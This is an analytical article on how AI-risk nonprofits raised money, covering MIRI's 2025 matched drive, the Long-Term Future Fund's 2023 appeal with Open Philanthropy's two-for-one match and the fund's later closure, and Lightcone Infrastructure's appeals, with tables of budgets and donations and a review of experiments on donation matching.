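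The budget already included between $600,000 and $1 million for new staff. MIRI had about seven people working on communications and did not know whether it would add one or two more or many more, partly because its funding was uncertain. It wanted someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, and someone else to measure which arguments worked. Its governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wanted to turn such plans into detailed proposals that politicians could use. The team was looking for people with policy experience and writers who could explain technical material to help with this.

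MIRI did not say what any of these jobs would cost or how many it would fill at each level of donations. In 2015, it had done so for the lower of its stepped targets. The 2025 appeal also had a stretch target of $10 million, which would allow faster hiring and a wider range of experiments while keeping two years of runway, but MIRI was no more specific about how it would spend the extra $4 million.

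### Who gave

Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to claim the full $1.6 million match. With the match, the total was $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. In January 2026 MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in direct gifts, and the figure rose as it added late cheques, employers' matching gifts and other payments that belonged to December. More than two-thirds of the money came in on or after 25 December.

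By the final count, donors had given about $200,000 more than they needed to claim the full match, so no single gift smaller than that changed the amount SFF paid. Donors could not have known this on the last day of the drive, when the total was much closer to the cap.

MIRI estimated that about 350 people gave, and divided them into previous and first-time donors. The dollar amounts below are calculated from its percentages.

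| | Donors | Share of direct gifts | Approximate amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12M | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68M | $3,500 |

MIRI described the money as coming from small donors, but the average gift was more than $5,000. About 50 people gave roughly that much or more. The average is rough because MIRI again counted all anonymous donors as one, and a few large gifts could have raised it a lot.

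Some of the larger donors had supported MIRI for a long time. It thanked 18 of them by name, including Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall, who had both put up matching money in 2014. Evans and another of the 18, Blake Borgeson, were on MIRI's board in 2024.

Returning donors provided most of the money, which partly settled MIRI's worry that people who had paid for its research would not pay for public warnings. But MIRI has had 4,872 contributors in its history, and only about one in thirty of the earlier ones gave to this drive. Many of the rest had probably lost touch during the six years without an appeal, so their absence is weak evidence of what they thought of the new strategy. New donors outnumbered returning ones, and the book may have brought some of them in.

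### Comparison with the 2017 drive

MIRI called the result the strongest in its fundraising history. This is true when matching money is included, but MIRI's donors gave more in December 2017. MIRI (2017) noted that the 2017 total includes matching money, so the table lists that money separately.

| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gifts | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |
| Match | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
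| Total | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |
| Donors | 358 | About 350 |
| Total as a share of the next year's planned budget | 89% | 43% |

Direct gifts were 18% lower in 2025, but the total was 36% higher because the match was more than five times as large. American consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between the two drives, so after adjusting for inflation, the totals were nearly equal and the fall in direct gifts was much steeper.

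The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 drive, since 2017 was an exceptional year for cryptocurrency. Without Buterin's gift, direct gifts in 2017 would have come to about $1.44 million, well below the 2025 figure. According to MIRI, the 2017 gifts also included $100,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was an organisation rather than an individual. Cryptocurrency prices fell through much of the last quarter of 2025, which MIRI thought might have reduced donations. MIRI still raised $1.8 million, after six years in which many of its supporters had got out of the habit of giving.

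### Questions about past spending

When MIRI posted its 2025 appeal on the EA Forum, one commenter asked for a list of what it had produced over the past several years and what each project had cost. The commenter thought MIRI's practice of keeping research private might be acceptable to a large donor who could ask questions confidentially, but was a poor basis for raising millions from the public. The commenter added that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could report the hours spent and whether work was continuing.

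A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason for the missing list. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It sought donors who were happy to fund a group of people on those terms. The employee said donors who wanted to buy a known product should give less of their money to MIRI.

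The commenter objected that other nonprofits also changed projects often and still had to explain their results to funders, and asked which of MIRI's bets had succeeded, which had failed, and how it had divided its budget between them. Speaking personally, the employee named MIRI's earlier mathematical research and the book as clear successes, and called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee said MIRI usually decided whether a project was worth doing and then looked for the money. They could not offer a budget comparison that would help an outsider judge future projects.

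That answer was frank about the failure, but it gave donors no costs and relied on a staff member's view of what counted as success. MIRI's audited accounts show some costs, such as the $4.3 million spent on salaries in 2024, two-thirds of all spending that year. But they do not break spending down by project, so a donor could not use them to work out what the failed research or the book had cost.

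Another critic objected to Yudkowsky's pay, which ProPublica lists as $599,970 for 2024, about 9% of MIRI's spending that year. The critic argued that MIRI was competing for money that could go to the world's poorest people or to other AI safety groups, and should expect close scrutiny. The critic also questioned whether Yudkowsky understood modern AI well enough to lead a campaign about it. The employee answered that many respected researchers thought he was worth listening to, including some who disagreed with him on a lot. The critic replied that agreeing with his warnings was different from vouching for his technical knowledge.

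### The gifts of early 2026

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its $6 million goal. But in January, when MIRI was about $2.8 million short by the count at that time, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete it. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which MIRI credits to him personally rather than to Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz's gift was more than five times the December donors' combined total. MIRI had raised $16.3 million, counting the match and both 2026 gifts, and the December donors had given 11% of that. The drive may still have helped attract the $2.9 million gift, since that donor wanted to complete the target MIRI had published. There is less reason to credit the drive with Moskovitz's gift, because MIRI did not link the two.

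MIRI reported that its reserves had roughly tripled, but the $16.3 million plus the $10 million it had expected to hold at the end of 2025 comes to about $26 million, which is closer to two and a half times as much. By either figure, its runway had grown from 15 months to more than three years at its planned rate of spending.

In its latest posts, from autumn 2026, MIRI gives away 1,000 electronic copies of the book and shares a memo on China's statements about AI governance, but doesn't announce a new fundraiser. It also introduces AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, which is consistent with its promise in the 2025 appeal to respond more to events. If MIRI receives no more money in 2026 and spends $8 million, it will end the year with about $18 million, above its two-year minimum of $16 million. If its spending grows to $10 million a year, it will end 2026 with about $16 million,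 roughly $4 million short of the $20 million minimum for that budget.

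## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 appeal and Open Philanthropy's match

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was running short of money to give away and asked the public for about $2.7 million over six months. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the fund's money the year before, offered to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors.

Unlike MIRI's donors, who paid for the staff of one organisation, the LTFF's donors paid for people the fund had yet to choose. Anyone could apply at any time. One fund manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average score passed a threshold, which rose when money was short. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives the threshold as 2.9 that August, up from an earlier range of 2.0 to 2.5. Between March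 2022 and March 2023 the fund approved 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $34,600.

Most of the managers had other jobs in research or running organisations, and worked a few hours a week for the fund, either unpaid or for $60 an hour. They often disagreed. When Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety, asked for $99,330, one manager strongly supported the grant and two others who studied it closely were unconvinced. The managers voted, and the grant passed. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fund leans towards funding a project when one manager is very excited and the rest are neutral, because it expects most of its impact to come from a few big successes.

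### Why Open Philanthropy stopped giving fixed grants

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, also worked at Open Philanthropy, as did Max Daniel, who chaired its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' running costs and supplied 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's money in 2022.

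On 2 August, Parikh announced in *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) that both chairs would step down and that he would report to a different board member. For the next six months, Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with the two-for-one match, up to $3.5 million for each fund. Donors therefore had to give a fund $1.75 million for it to receive the whole match. Open Philanthropy would not match other very large funders, such as anyone giving the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, because it did not want the funds to become dependent on another major donor.

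Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation, and Parikh wrote that the closure of the FTX Future Fund had made both sides keener on it. EA Funds hoped that small projects would rely less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It also wanted to support work that Open Philanthropy rated less highly. Some of Parikh's fund managers had thought they should defer to Open Philanthropy more than he, or even the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds, thought necessary.

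Writing for Open Philanthropy in the same announcement, Zabel said the match was meant to give more weight to outsiders who had looked at the funds and liked them, so readers should not take it as a strong endorsement. She wanted other grantmakers to exist as a guard against Open Philanthropy's blind spots, but she also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. In the second appeal, on 29 August, fund manager Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted fewer ties partly to limit the reputational damage if something went wrong. EA Funds thought the ties put its own reputation at risk too.

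Some donors had also disliked how close the two funds were to Open Philanthropy. One long-time donor commented that the funds had looked like a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and its friends, but added that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF.

In the short run, the match could make the LTFF more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If donors gave just enough to claim all of it, Open Philanthropy would supply two-thirds of the money, up from 40% in 2022. Even if the LTFF raised its full target, including donations beyond the match, Open Philanthropy's share would be 56%. But other donors would now decide how much Open Philanthropy paid, and they could send it a signal by giving nothing.

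The day after the appeal, Linch opened a discussion in which a reader asked the managers why Open Philanthropy didn't fund the waiting applications. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had called them some of the best he had seen as a grantmaker. Bergal, speaking for herself, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had no open application for most of this research, and only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Habryka thought it would need more staff to handle the LTFF's roughly 250 small grants a year. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy did not want an obligation to evaluate everything the LTFF couldn't afford. The lack of an Open Philanthropy grant was therefore weak evidence that it had considered a project and turned it down.

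### How large was the gap?

Parikh thought the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on good projects. He expected about $120,000 a month in donations, based on recent giving, and the match would triple that to $360,000. That left $640,000 a month of projects unfunded. Since Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each one donated, about $213,000 a month in extra donations would close the gap.

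Zhang's figures four weeks later were quite different. The table sets out both calculations over the full six months.

| | 2 August | 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Money wanted for grants | $6.0M | $6.0M |
| Share of running costs | — | $0.2M |
| Donations expected anyway | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| Match on those donations | $1.44M | $1.4M |
| Shortfall | $3.84M | $4.1M |
| Extra donations needed | $1.27M | $2.0M |
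| Match on the extra donations | $2.57M | $2.1M |

The first calculation left out the cap on Open Philanthropy's match, so its two match figures total about $4 million, $0.5 million more than Open Philanthropy had offered. Correcting this raises the extra donations needed by about $0.5 million, and the fund's share of running costs adds another $0.2 million. Zhang's $2.7 million target consists of the $0.7 million he expected anyway and $2 million in extra donations. About the last $950,000 would not be matched.

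The figure of $1 million a month depended on the fund's judgment of how good a project had to be to receive a grant. On 11 August, between the two appeals, the fund had put its six-month target at $5 million.

Parikh blamed falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices for some of the drop in donations. Zhang attributed much of it to the FTX crash. Parikh also admitted he had spent little time on donors. He estimated the fund put about a hundred times as much effort into evaluating grants as into raising money.

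### What donors gave

By 13 September the LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and firm pledges, and the Infrastructure Fund had about $500,000. With the match, the LTFF had $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang told donors that the two funds were no longer very short of money for the period, though both could use more.

Giving to the LTFF then slowed sharply. By mid-November donors had filled about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million, only $180,000 more than two months earlier. That was slower than Parikh had expected without any appeal, perhaps because the September figure already included promised gifts. The rest arrived within about five weeks, and on 21 December Zhang reported in a comment on the EA Funds announcement that the LTFF's match was full.

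By then, the Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of a possible $3.5 million in matching funds, which implies about $650,000 from donors. Zhang did not expect it to claim the rest by the end-of-January deadline. He suggested that anyone who liked the two funds about equally should give to the Infrastructure Fund, because its match was still available.

Some of the money came from a grantmaking budget on Manifund rather than personal donations. Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF manager, controlled the budget and committed most of what remained in it to the LTFF. He thought the LTFF's shortage of money justified this, but he worried that it somewhat defeated the budget's purpose, which was to let people outside the existing grantmakers choose projects.

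The appeal also took time from the fund's ordinary work. Applicants were waiting about two months on average for an answer, and the median wait was about one month. Zhang said he was putting fundraising and public communication ahead of quick replies, and that the fund was holding some good applications in the hope of more money. One critic pointed out that the website promised an answer within eight weeks, and thought donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy might do better to look elsewhere. Parikh agreed the fund was too slow but doubted that other funders in the field were faster. Another commenter, who had raised money for ordinary charities, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders.

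### What the extra money paid for

The LTFF tried to show donors what additional donations would fund, rather than the best or average work that people often assume their gifts support. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each price range and combined them into fictional examples.

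| Money available over six months | Examples of grants it would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1M | $120,000 for a year of research into how language models work inside; $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety |
| $5M | $75,000 for a recent graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish |
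| $7.5M | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at other organisations; $85,000 for someone whose last grant had produced little |
| $10M | $12,000 towards a philosophy degree; $2,000 to present a paper the managers did not think mattered much |

The $3.3 million available in September was enough for everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier. Donations that autumn therefore mostly funded promising but unproven people, many early in their careers. The order of applications is approximate, because managers scored them carefully near the threshold and loosely elsewhere.

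In November the fund published another set of fictionalised applications, based on ones it had narrowly turned down. One was from a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000, half his previous salary, to spend six months moving into AI safety. Another applicant wanted $25,000 to study how Australia would cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. By the time Zhang and colleagues published their payout report in June 2024, the funding threshold had fallen to about its early 2023 level, and they told donors to read the list as grants the fund would now narrowly accept. The list is probably the best available indication of what the drive paid for.

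Some of the fund's grants were very small. It paid $1,500 for computing time so that Joshua Clymer could test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on harder ones. He found that they often did not, and published a paper and a benchmark. The managers warned that the grants they highlight are better than typical ones, so his result is weak evidence of what an average donation achieved.

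Even with the match, the fund never returned to its earlier size.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Average per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Number of grants | 327 | 141 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The earlier figures are from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Monthly spending fell by over a third, to about half of the $1 million Parikh had wanted. It would presumably have fallen further without the appeal, since the fund started August with only about $1 million in reserves and firm promises.

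### Was the match worth two extra dollars?

The charity evaluator GiveWell has criticised many donation matches as illusory, because the big donor would have given the same money anyway. Open Philanthropy's match seems to have been real. Zhang was reasonably confident that the LTFF would not get the money without public donations, and the Infrastructure Fund left millions in matching money unclaimed, which supports his view.

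The older arrangement had the fungibility problem that MIRI faced in 2016, with the roles reversed. If individuals gave the LTFF another dollar, Open Philanthropy might reduce its next grant by a dollar and spend the money on something else. Linch argued that the match made this less likely, because larger public donations now increased Open Philanthropy's contribution.

Zabel wrote that the $2 Open Philanthropy gave for each $1 donated would otherwise probably have gone to its other grants for the long-term future. A donor who gave $1 therefore added $1 to the field and moved another $2 from Open Philanthropy's other grants to the LTFF.

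The benefit of the move depends on how good those other grants were. If a dollar does one unit of good at the LTFF and *x* units in Open Philanthropy's other grants, a $1 gift produces 3 units at the LTFF and forgoes 2*x* elsewhere, a net gain of 3 − 2*x*.

| Good done by a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other grants (LTFF = 1) | Net gain from giving the LTFF $1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
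| 1.5 | 0 |

For a donor who thought the LTFF and Open Philanthropy's other grants were equally good, the match added nothing, because a dollar would do one unit of good with or without it. A donor who thought Open Philanthropy's other grants were more than one and a half times as good should not have given to the LTFF, since the match would pull money away from better projects. Zhang made the same point less formally when he warned donors that the altruistic value of the match could be much less than three times their gift. Donors who trusted the LTFF's judgment well above Open Philanthropy's had the most reason to give, and Zabel had said she wanted to hear from them.

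The same calculation applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's later matches for MIRI and Lightcone, because that fund also has other AI safety projects to support. Facebook's Giving Tuesday match came closer to the full multiple, since little of that money would otherwise have gone to AI safety.

### Do matches make people give more?

A match can also raise money by persuading people to give who otherwise would not. The economists Karlan and List tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), using letters that an American civil liberties group sent to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. A randomly chosen two-thirds received letters offering a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The other third got the same letter without the offer.

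| | No match | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Raised per letter, without the match | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Average gift | $45.54 | $45.14 | $45.34 | $41.25 |

Overall, the matches raised donations per letter by 19%. The increase came from more people giving, since the average gift did not rise. Larger matches did not clearly raise more than smaller ones, although professional fundraisers commonly recommend them. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy could have matched donations one to one and raised about as much from other donors.

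In Karlan and List's experiment, the match raised donations per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 but had almost no effect in the other states. They suggest that the political climate around donors affects how they respond, but they had not designed the experiment to explain the difference.

A later paper, *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011), found that a match tended to encourage a charity's active supporters, but had no effect on lapsed ones or even put them off. The gain may also be temporary. Karlan and List describe an experiment in Zurich in which a match of 50 cents per dollar led more students to give at first, but the students offered the match later gave less than those who had never been offered it.

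A match may work partly because it gets attention or makes a charity look trustworthy. In theory, a one-for-one match and a 50% refund should have the same effect, because either way a donor pays 50 cents for each dollar the charity receives. But when Clochard, Imai and colleagues combined the results of many experiments, they found that a 1% fall in the cost of giving went with a 2.44% rise in donations under matches and a 0.73% rise under refunds. The difference was smaller in real fundraising than in the laboratory.

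A charity with a large donor can announce the gift and ask others to add to it instead of offering a match, which Epperson et al. (2019) consider in their review of the experiments. Karlan and List mention a trial with 3,000 Sierra Club supporters in which this seemed to work better than a one-for-one match, though the sample was too small to be sure. An announced gift of $3.5 million would have closed most of the LTFF's gap at once. But it would have left Open Philanthropy deciding how much the fund received, an arrangement both sides wanted to end.

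These experiments are an imperfect guide to the LTFF's donors. The civil liberties group left out anyone who had ever given it more than $1,000, and most of its members were over 65. People who read long forum posts about marginal grants may be more sceptical of a match, or more responsive to a good one. One donor on Manifund told Zhang that he would keep giving while the match lasted because it was "too good of a deal".

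Parikh had expected the LTFF to receive about $550,000 between 2 August and 21 December, but it received at least $1.75 million, more than three times as much. The Infrastructure Fund is a rough comparison, since it had the same match over the same period, and it received about twice what he expected. Something besides the match must explain why the LTFF exceeded his expectations by more, such as interest in AI safety or the LTFF's detailed posts about what it would fund. Neither fund had a control group, so it is impossible to say how much either would have raised from the same appeal without the match.

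### The fund's later appeals and its closure

In December 2023 the managers started a second fund, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, for donors who cared about AI but not about the LTFF's other subjects. According to the ARM Fund's *Grants*, it planned to take a similar approach. Zhang joined EA Funds full-time. The LTFF kept asking for money in later giving seasons, without another match on this scale. On 29 November 2024 it published *The grant decision boundary*, another list of near misses and narrow acceptances with a request for donations.

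A few days later, Linch (2024) made a broader argument in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*. AI companies paid for much of the technical research on AI safety, and he thought some researchers needed other funding so they could criticise those companies freely. Many large funders would not make grants small enough for a single person. He argued that the LTFF needed at least well over $1 million a year to fund these researchers properly, since $1 million pays for only about ten people. That minimum was far below the $1 million a month of the 2023 appeal.

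One reader suggested letting donors choose between separate pots for research, career changes and new fields. Zhang was interested but saw a fungibility problem within the fund. If half the donors reserved their money for research, the managers could spend more of the other donors' money on everything else, and the total for research might not change.

Manifund estimates that the LTFF gave out $1.2 million in 2025, about what it had once hoped to spend in five weeks. EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism, which it had left in 2020. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* presents the merger as a way to help diversify the movement's funding.

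The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in 2026, roughly three times what it had granted the year before, so a lack of money does not seem to have been the reason. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the manager who wrote the announcement had begun to avoid them. The LTFF had separated from Open Philanthropy partly over reputation and independence, but its new parent charity also limited it.

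The managers chose not to transfer the LTFF's name, because they thought its track record belonged to the people who had made the grants. About $2.8 million of the balance was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka had just started. Lightcone waived its 5% fee. One commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the more serious conflict of interest was over which friends and former colleagues would receive the grants.

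The remaining $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. The fund is asking for donations, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* sets no target or closing date. The new team asks donors to judge it by its quarterly reports and promised the first by the end of 2026.

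## Lightcone Infrastructure's appeals to stay open

Lightcone Infrastructure, whose new grantmaking platform took on most of the LTFF's leftover funds, has twice asked the public for enough money to survive. It is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, run by Oliver Habryka, that builds things for other people working on AI risk. It runs LessWrong, the forum where many likely donors read appeals, and Lighthaven, a former hotel that it rents out for conferences and training programmes. It also designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years.

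Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, but by 2016 it was nearly inactive, according to the history Habryka posted on Manifund. Habryka rebuilt the software and launched the new version in late 2017. The site is free to read and carries no advertising, so Lightcone mostly asks for donations from people who already use its work. One donor decided to give $3,000 by asking what amount would keep the forum running if every user followed the same rule.

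### The loss of its large funders

According to Leo, an editor of the EA Forum's wiki, LessWrong and Lightcone had received over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $2 million from the FTX Future Fund and $760,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent at least $6 million renovating it.

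After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sued to recover the money the Future Fund had given Lightcone. Lightcone returned about half of it and spent another 15% on legal fees. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. By late 2024, Good Ventures had ruled out further grants to Lightcone, although staff who had evaluated it still thought well of LessWrong.

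SFF kept giving to Lightcone, but about half of its evaluators usually had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they had friends there, which reduced the amount SFF recommended.

Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. After the FTX collapse, it posted a short request for $3 million to $6 million. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who were also large donors to MIRI, gave $1 million each. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

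### The first drive, winter 2024 to 2025

Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when it opened a full public drive in late 2024. It asked for $3 million, about $1 million more than it expected to need in an ordinary year. The extra million was for interest on Lighthaven's mortgage. The 2024 payment had been due in November, but the lender agreed to wait until March 2025, so two payments fell within the same twelve months.

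| Budget for the next year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff | $1.4M |
| Running Lighthaven | $1.6M |
| Interest on Lighthaven | $1.0M |
| Hosting, software, and software and accounting staff | $0.45M |
| Minus expected income from Lighthaven | −$2.55M |
| Ordinary shortfall | $1.9M |
| Plus the deferred interest | $1.0M |
| Needed from donors | $2.9M |

Habryka said the first million would cover the deferred interest and keep Lightcone going until May, the second would last until the next interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year. These targets showed how long Lightcone could stay open, whereas MIRI's stepped targets in 2015 had shown how much faster it could grow.

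The drive had raised over $2.1 million when it closed in January 2025, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000 to follow. About 600 people gave, more than in any of MIRI's drives, and the average gift was more than $3,000. One donor opened the drive with $150,000 and another gave $100,000, so the typical gift was probably well below the average.

Lightcone had raised more than the $2 million that Habryka thought it needed to avoid closing or making very extensive cuts, but it still didn't have enough for both interest payments. Its backup plan was to borrow against a building it owned next to Lighthaven, worth about $1 million, at rates Habryka considered pretty bad. It didn't have to, because individuals had paid for most of the year and SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it more money in the middle of 2025 to cover the rest.

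### Lighthaven's finances

Habryka had hoped that Lighthaven would soon pay for itself. Its income exceeded his forecasts in both 2024 and 2025, but so did its costs. The table compares the forecasts he gave donors with what happened. The 2024 results are from late that year and include the interest that Lightcone did not pay until 2025.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
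|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Income | $1.0M | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | None | $0.4M |

The 2025 costs include about $300,000 in property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and if it succeeds it will get that money back, leaving the venue only about $100,000 short for the year.

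One customer, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the total income. It then decided to hold its next summer programme in its own space. Habryka still expected income to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, because most other customers pay more per day. He was less sure that Lightcone could fill all the empty weeks within the year. He told readers that finding Lighthaven a $40,000 booking for a smaller event would help about as much as donating $15,000.

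Lightcone used about $3.1 million of donations in 2025.

| What donations covered in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's shortfall for the year | $0.4M |
| The interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0M |
| LessWrong and all other projects | $1.7M |
| Total | $3.1M |

About 45% of the money went to Lighthaven. Without the deferred interest, its share would have been about 19%, which is a better guide to what donors in the next drive were paying for.

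### The second drive, from December 2025

By December 2025, Lightcone had less than a month of runway. Its new appeal was almost 15,000 words long and again aimed for $3 million, but this time Habryka gave a minimum below which he expected Lightcone to close.

| Raised | What Habryka expected |
|---|---|
| Less than $1.4M | Lightcone would close and start selling Lighthaven, unless it had firm promises of more money |
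| $1.4M | It would survive by mortgaging the building next door, at a cost of about $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income |
| $2M | It would continue as before, probably with another major project and one or two new hires |
| $3M | It could do more work on AI tools for LessWrong, software for grantmakers and public communication about AI risk |

The $2 million level included some growth, so Lightcone could probably have kept all its existing work going on slightly less.

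The progress bar had marks at $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, but none at $1.4 million. One reader had seen the $1.4 million figure and still took the first mark to mean that Lightcone needed only $1 million to survive. Habryka replied that a mark at $1.4 million would make people focus too much on that threshold, even though Lightcone would still have to make major cuts after reaching it. But leaving it out made it harder for donors trying to keep Lightcone open to see how far it was from $1.4 million.

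Scott Alexander told his readers about the drive in *Open Thread 413* and credited Lightcone with the hard work behind many of the resources they used.

### Why the match was 12.5%

SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, on up to $2.6 million of gifts, for a maximum of $325,000. Open Philanthropy had offered the LTFF two dollars for every dollar donated in 2023, and SFF matched gifts to MIRI one to one in the same month as Lightcone's drive.

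Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, which the FTX settlement halved. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, had helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on his future donations. In return, he would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million.

A donor who gave $1,000 therefore brought in $125 from Tallinn and reduced what Lightcone owed him by another $125. The reduction did not help pay the 2026 bills. But Habryka said that if the drive met its full target, Lightcone would be very close to again receiving the full grants SFF recommended for it, which could be worth a lot in later years.

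The match was too small to change most donors' decisions. It would cancel out all the benefit of a gift only if SFF's other grants did nine times as much good per dollar as Lightcone. The same calculation for the LTFF's match gave a threshold of one and a half times.

### How much the second drive raised

By March 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,404,191 from 64 supporters on the donation site Every.org, just over the amount it needed to survive. By June, the counter on its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had reached $1,457,155 of its $2 million goal. If SFF matched all of that at 12.5%, it would add about $182,000, bringing the total to about $1.64 million.

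Lightcone probably raised more than the counter showed. The 64 supporters gave about $22,000 each on average, compared with about $3,500 for the 600 donors to the previous drive, so many smaller gifts may have arrived another way. Lightcone also accepted shares, cryptocurrency and transfers directly. To reach $2 million with the match, it needed about $1.78 million from donors, about $320,000 more than the counter's total.

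One version of Lightcone's Manifund page shows $82,005 raised towards a goal of $1 million, next to an older description of the project. Habryka later replaced that description with the text of the December appeal, so much or all of the money may have come in before the drive began.

At least one large supporter, who had given $100,000 the year before, decided not to give again and posted the private messages explaining why. The donor still valued LessWrong but had little enthusiasm for Lightcone's campaigns to influence public opinion or its work for a group of Democrats. They would have preferred a couple of people to keep the forum running while the rest of the team did research or built something new. Two other donors, a couple, gave $100,000, about twice their previous gift, mainly because less of their wealth was now tied up in private companies. With gifts of that size, a few people's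 circumstances could change the total raised by several percent, as they had in MIRI's drives.

### How Lightcone argued that it was worth the money

Both appeals tried to put a dollar value on Lightcone's work. Habryka warned that his estimates were very rough and that most measured how many people Lightcone reached rather than whether reaching them did any good. He thought *AI 2027* had probably helped, but said this was not obvious.

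Habryka also estimated how much it would have cost to buy the *AI 2027* website's traffic through advertising. The site had about 10 million page views from 5 million visitors in 2025, and advertisers pay about $2 per click for the kind of reader it attracted. He multiplied the page views by the price per click to get about $20 million. The project had cost roughly $750,000.

One click can lead to several page views, so the 5 million visitors are a better basis for the calculation. Using them halves the result to $10 million. Lightcone can claim only part of that, since Habryka credited it with about 30% of the project's impact, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote most of the scenario, put its share closer to 15%.

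| How to value the traffic | Whole project | Lightcone's share at 30% | Lightcone's share at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying 10 million page views at $2 each | $20M | $6M | $3M |
| Buying 5 million visits at $2 each | $10M | $3M | $1.5M |
| Selling advertising on 10 million page views | $20,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |

The last row uses another of Habryka's figures, that websites with advertising earn about $2 per thousand views. At that rate, the same traffic would have brought in only $20,000. The result changes by a factor of up to a thousand depending on whether the attention is valued at what it would cost to buy or what it would sell for. The estimate shows that the website reached a lot of people cheaply, but it gives no good reason to value Lightcone's part at $6 million rather than a small fraction of that.

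The estimate for Lighthaven is better founded because it starts from what customers said they would pay. In 2024 Lightcone asked organisations it already knew for the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next best option. It then charged them halfway between that price and its cost of hosting the event. If an event cost $100,000 to host and the organiser would pay up to $200,000, Lightcone would charge $150,000, and the organiser would get something worth a third more than it paid.

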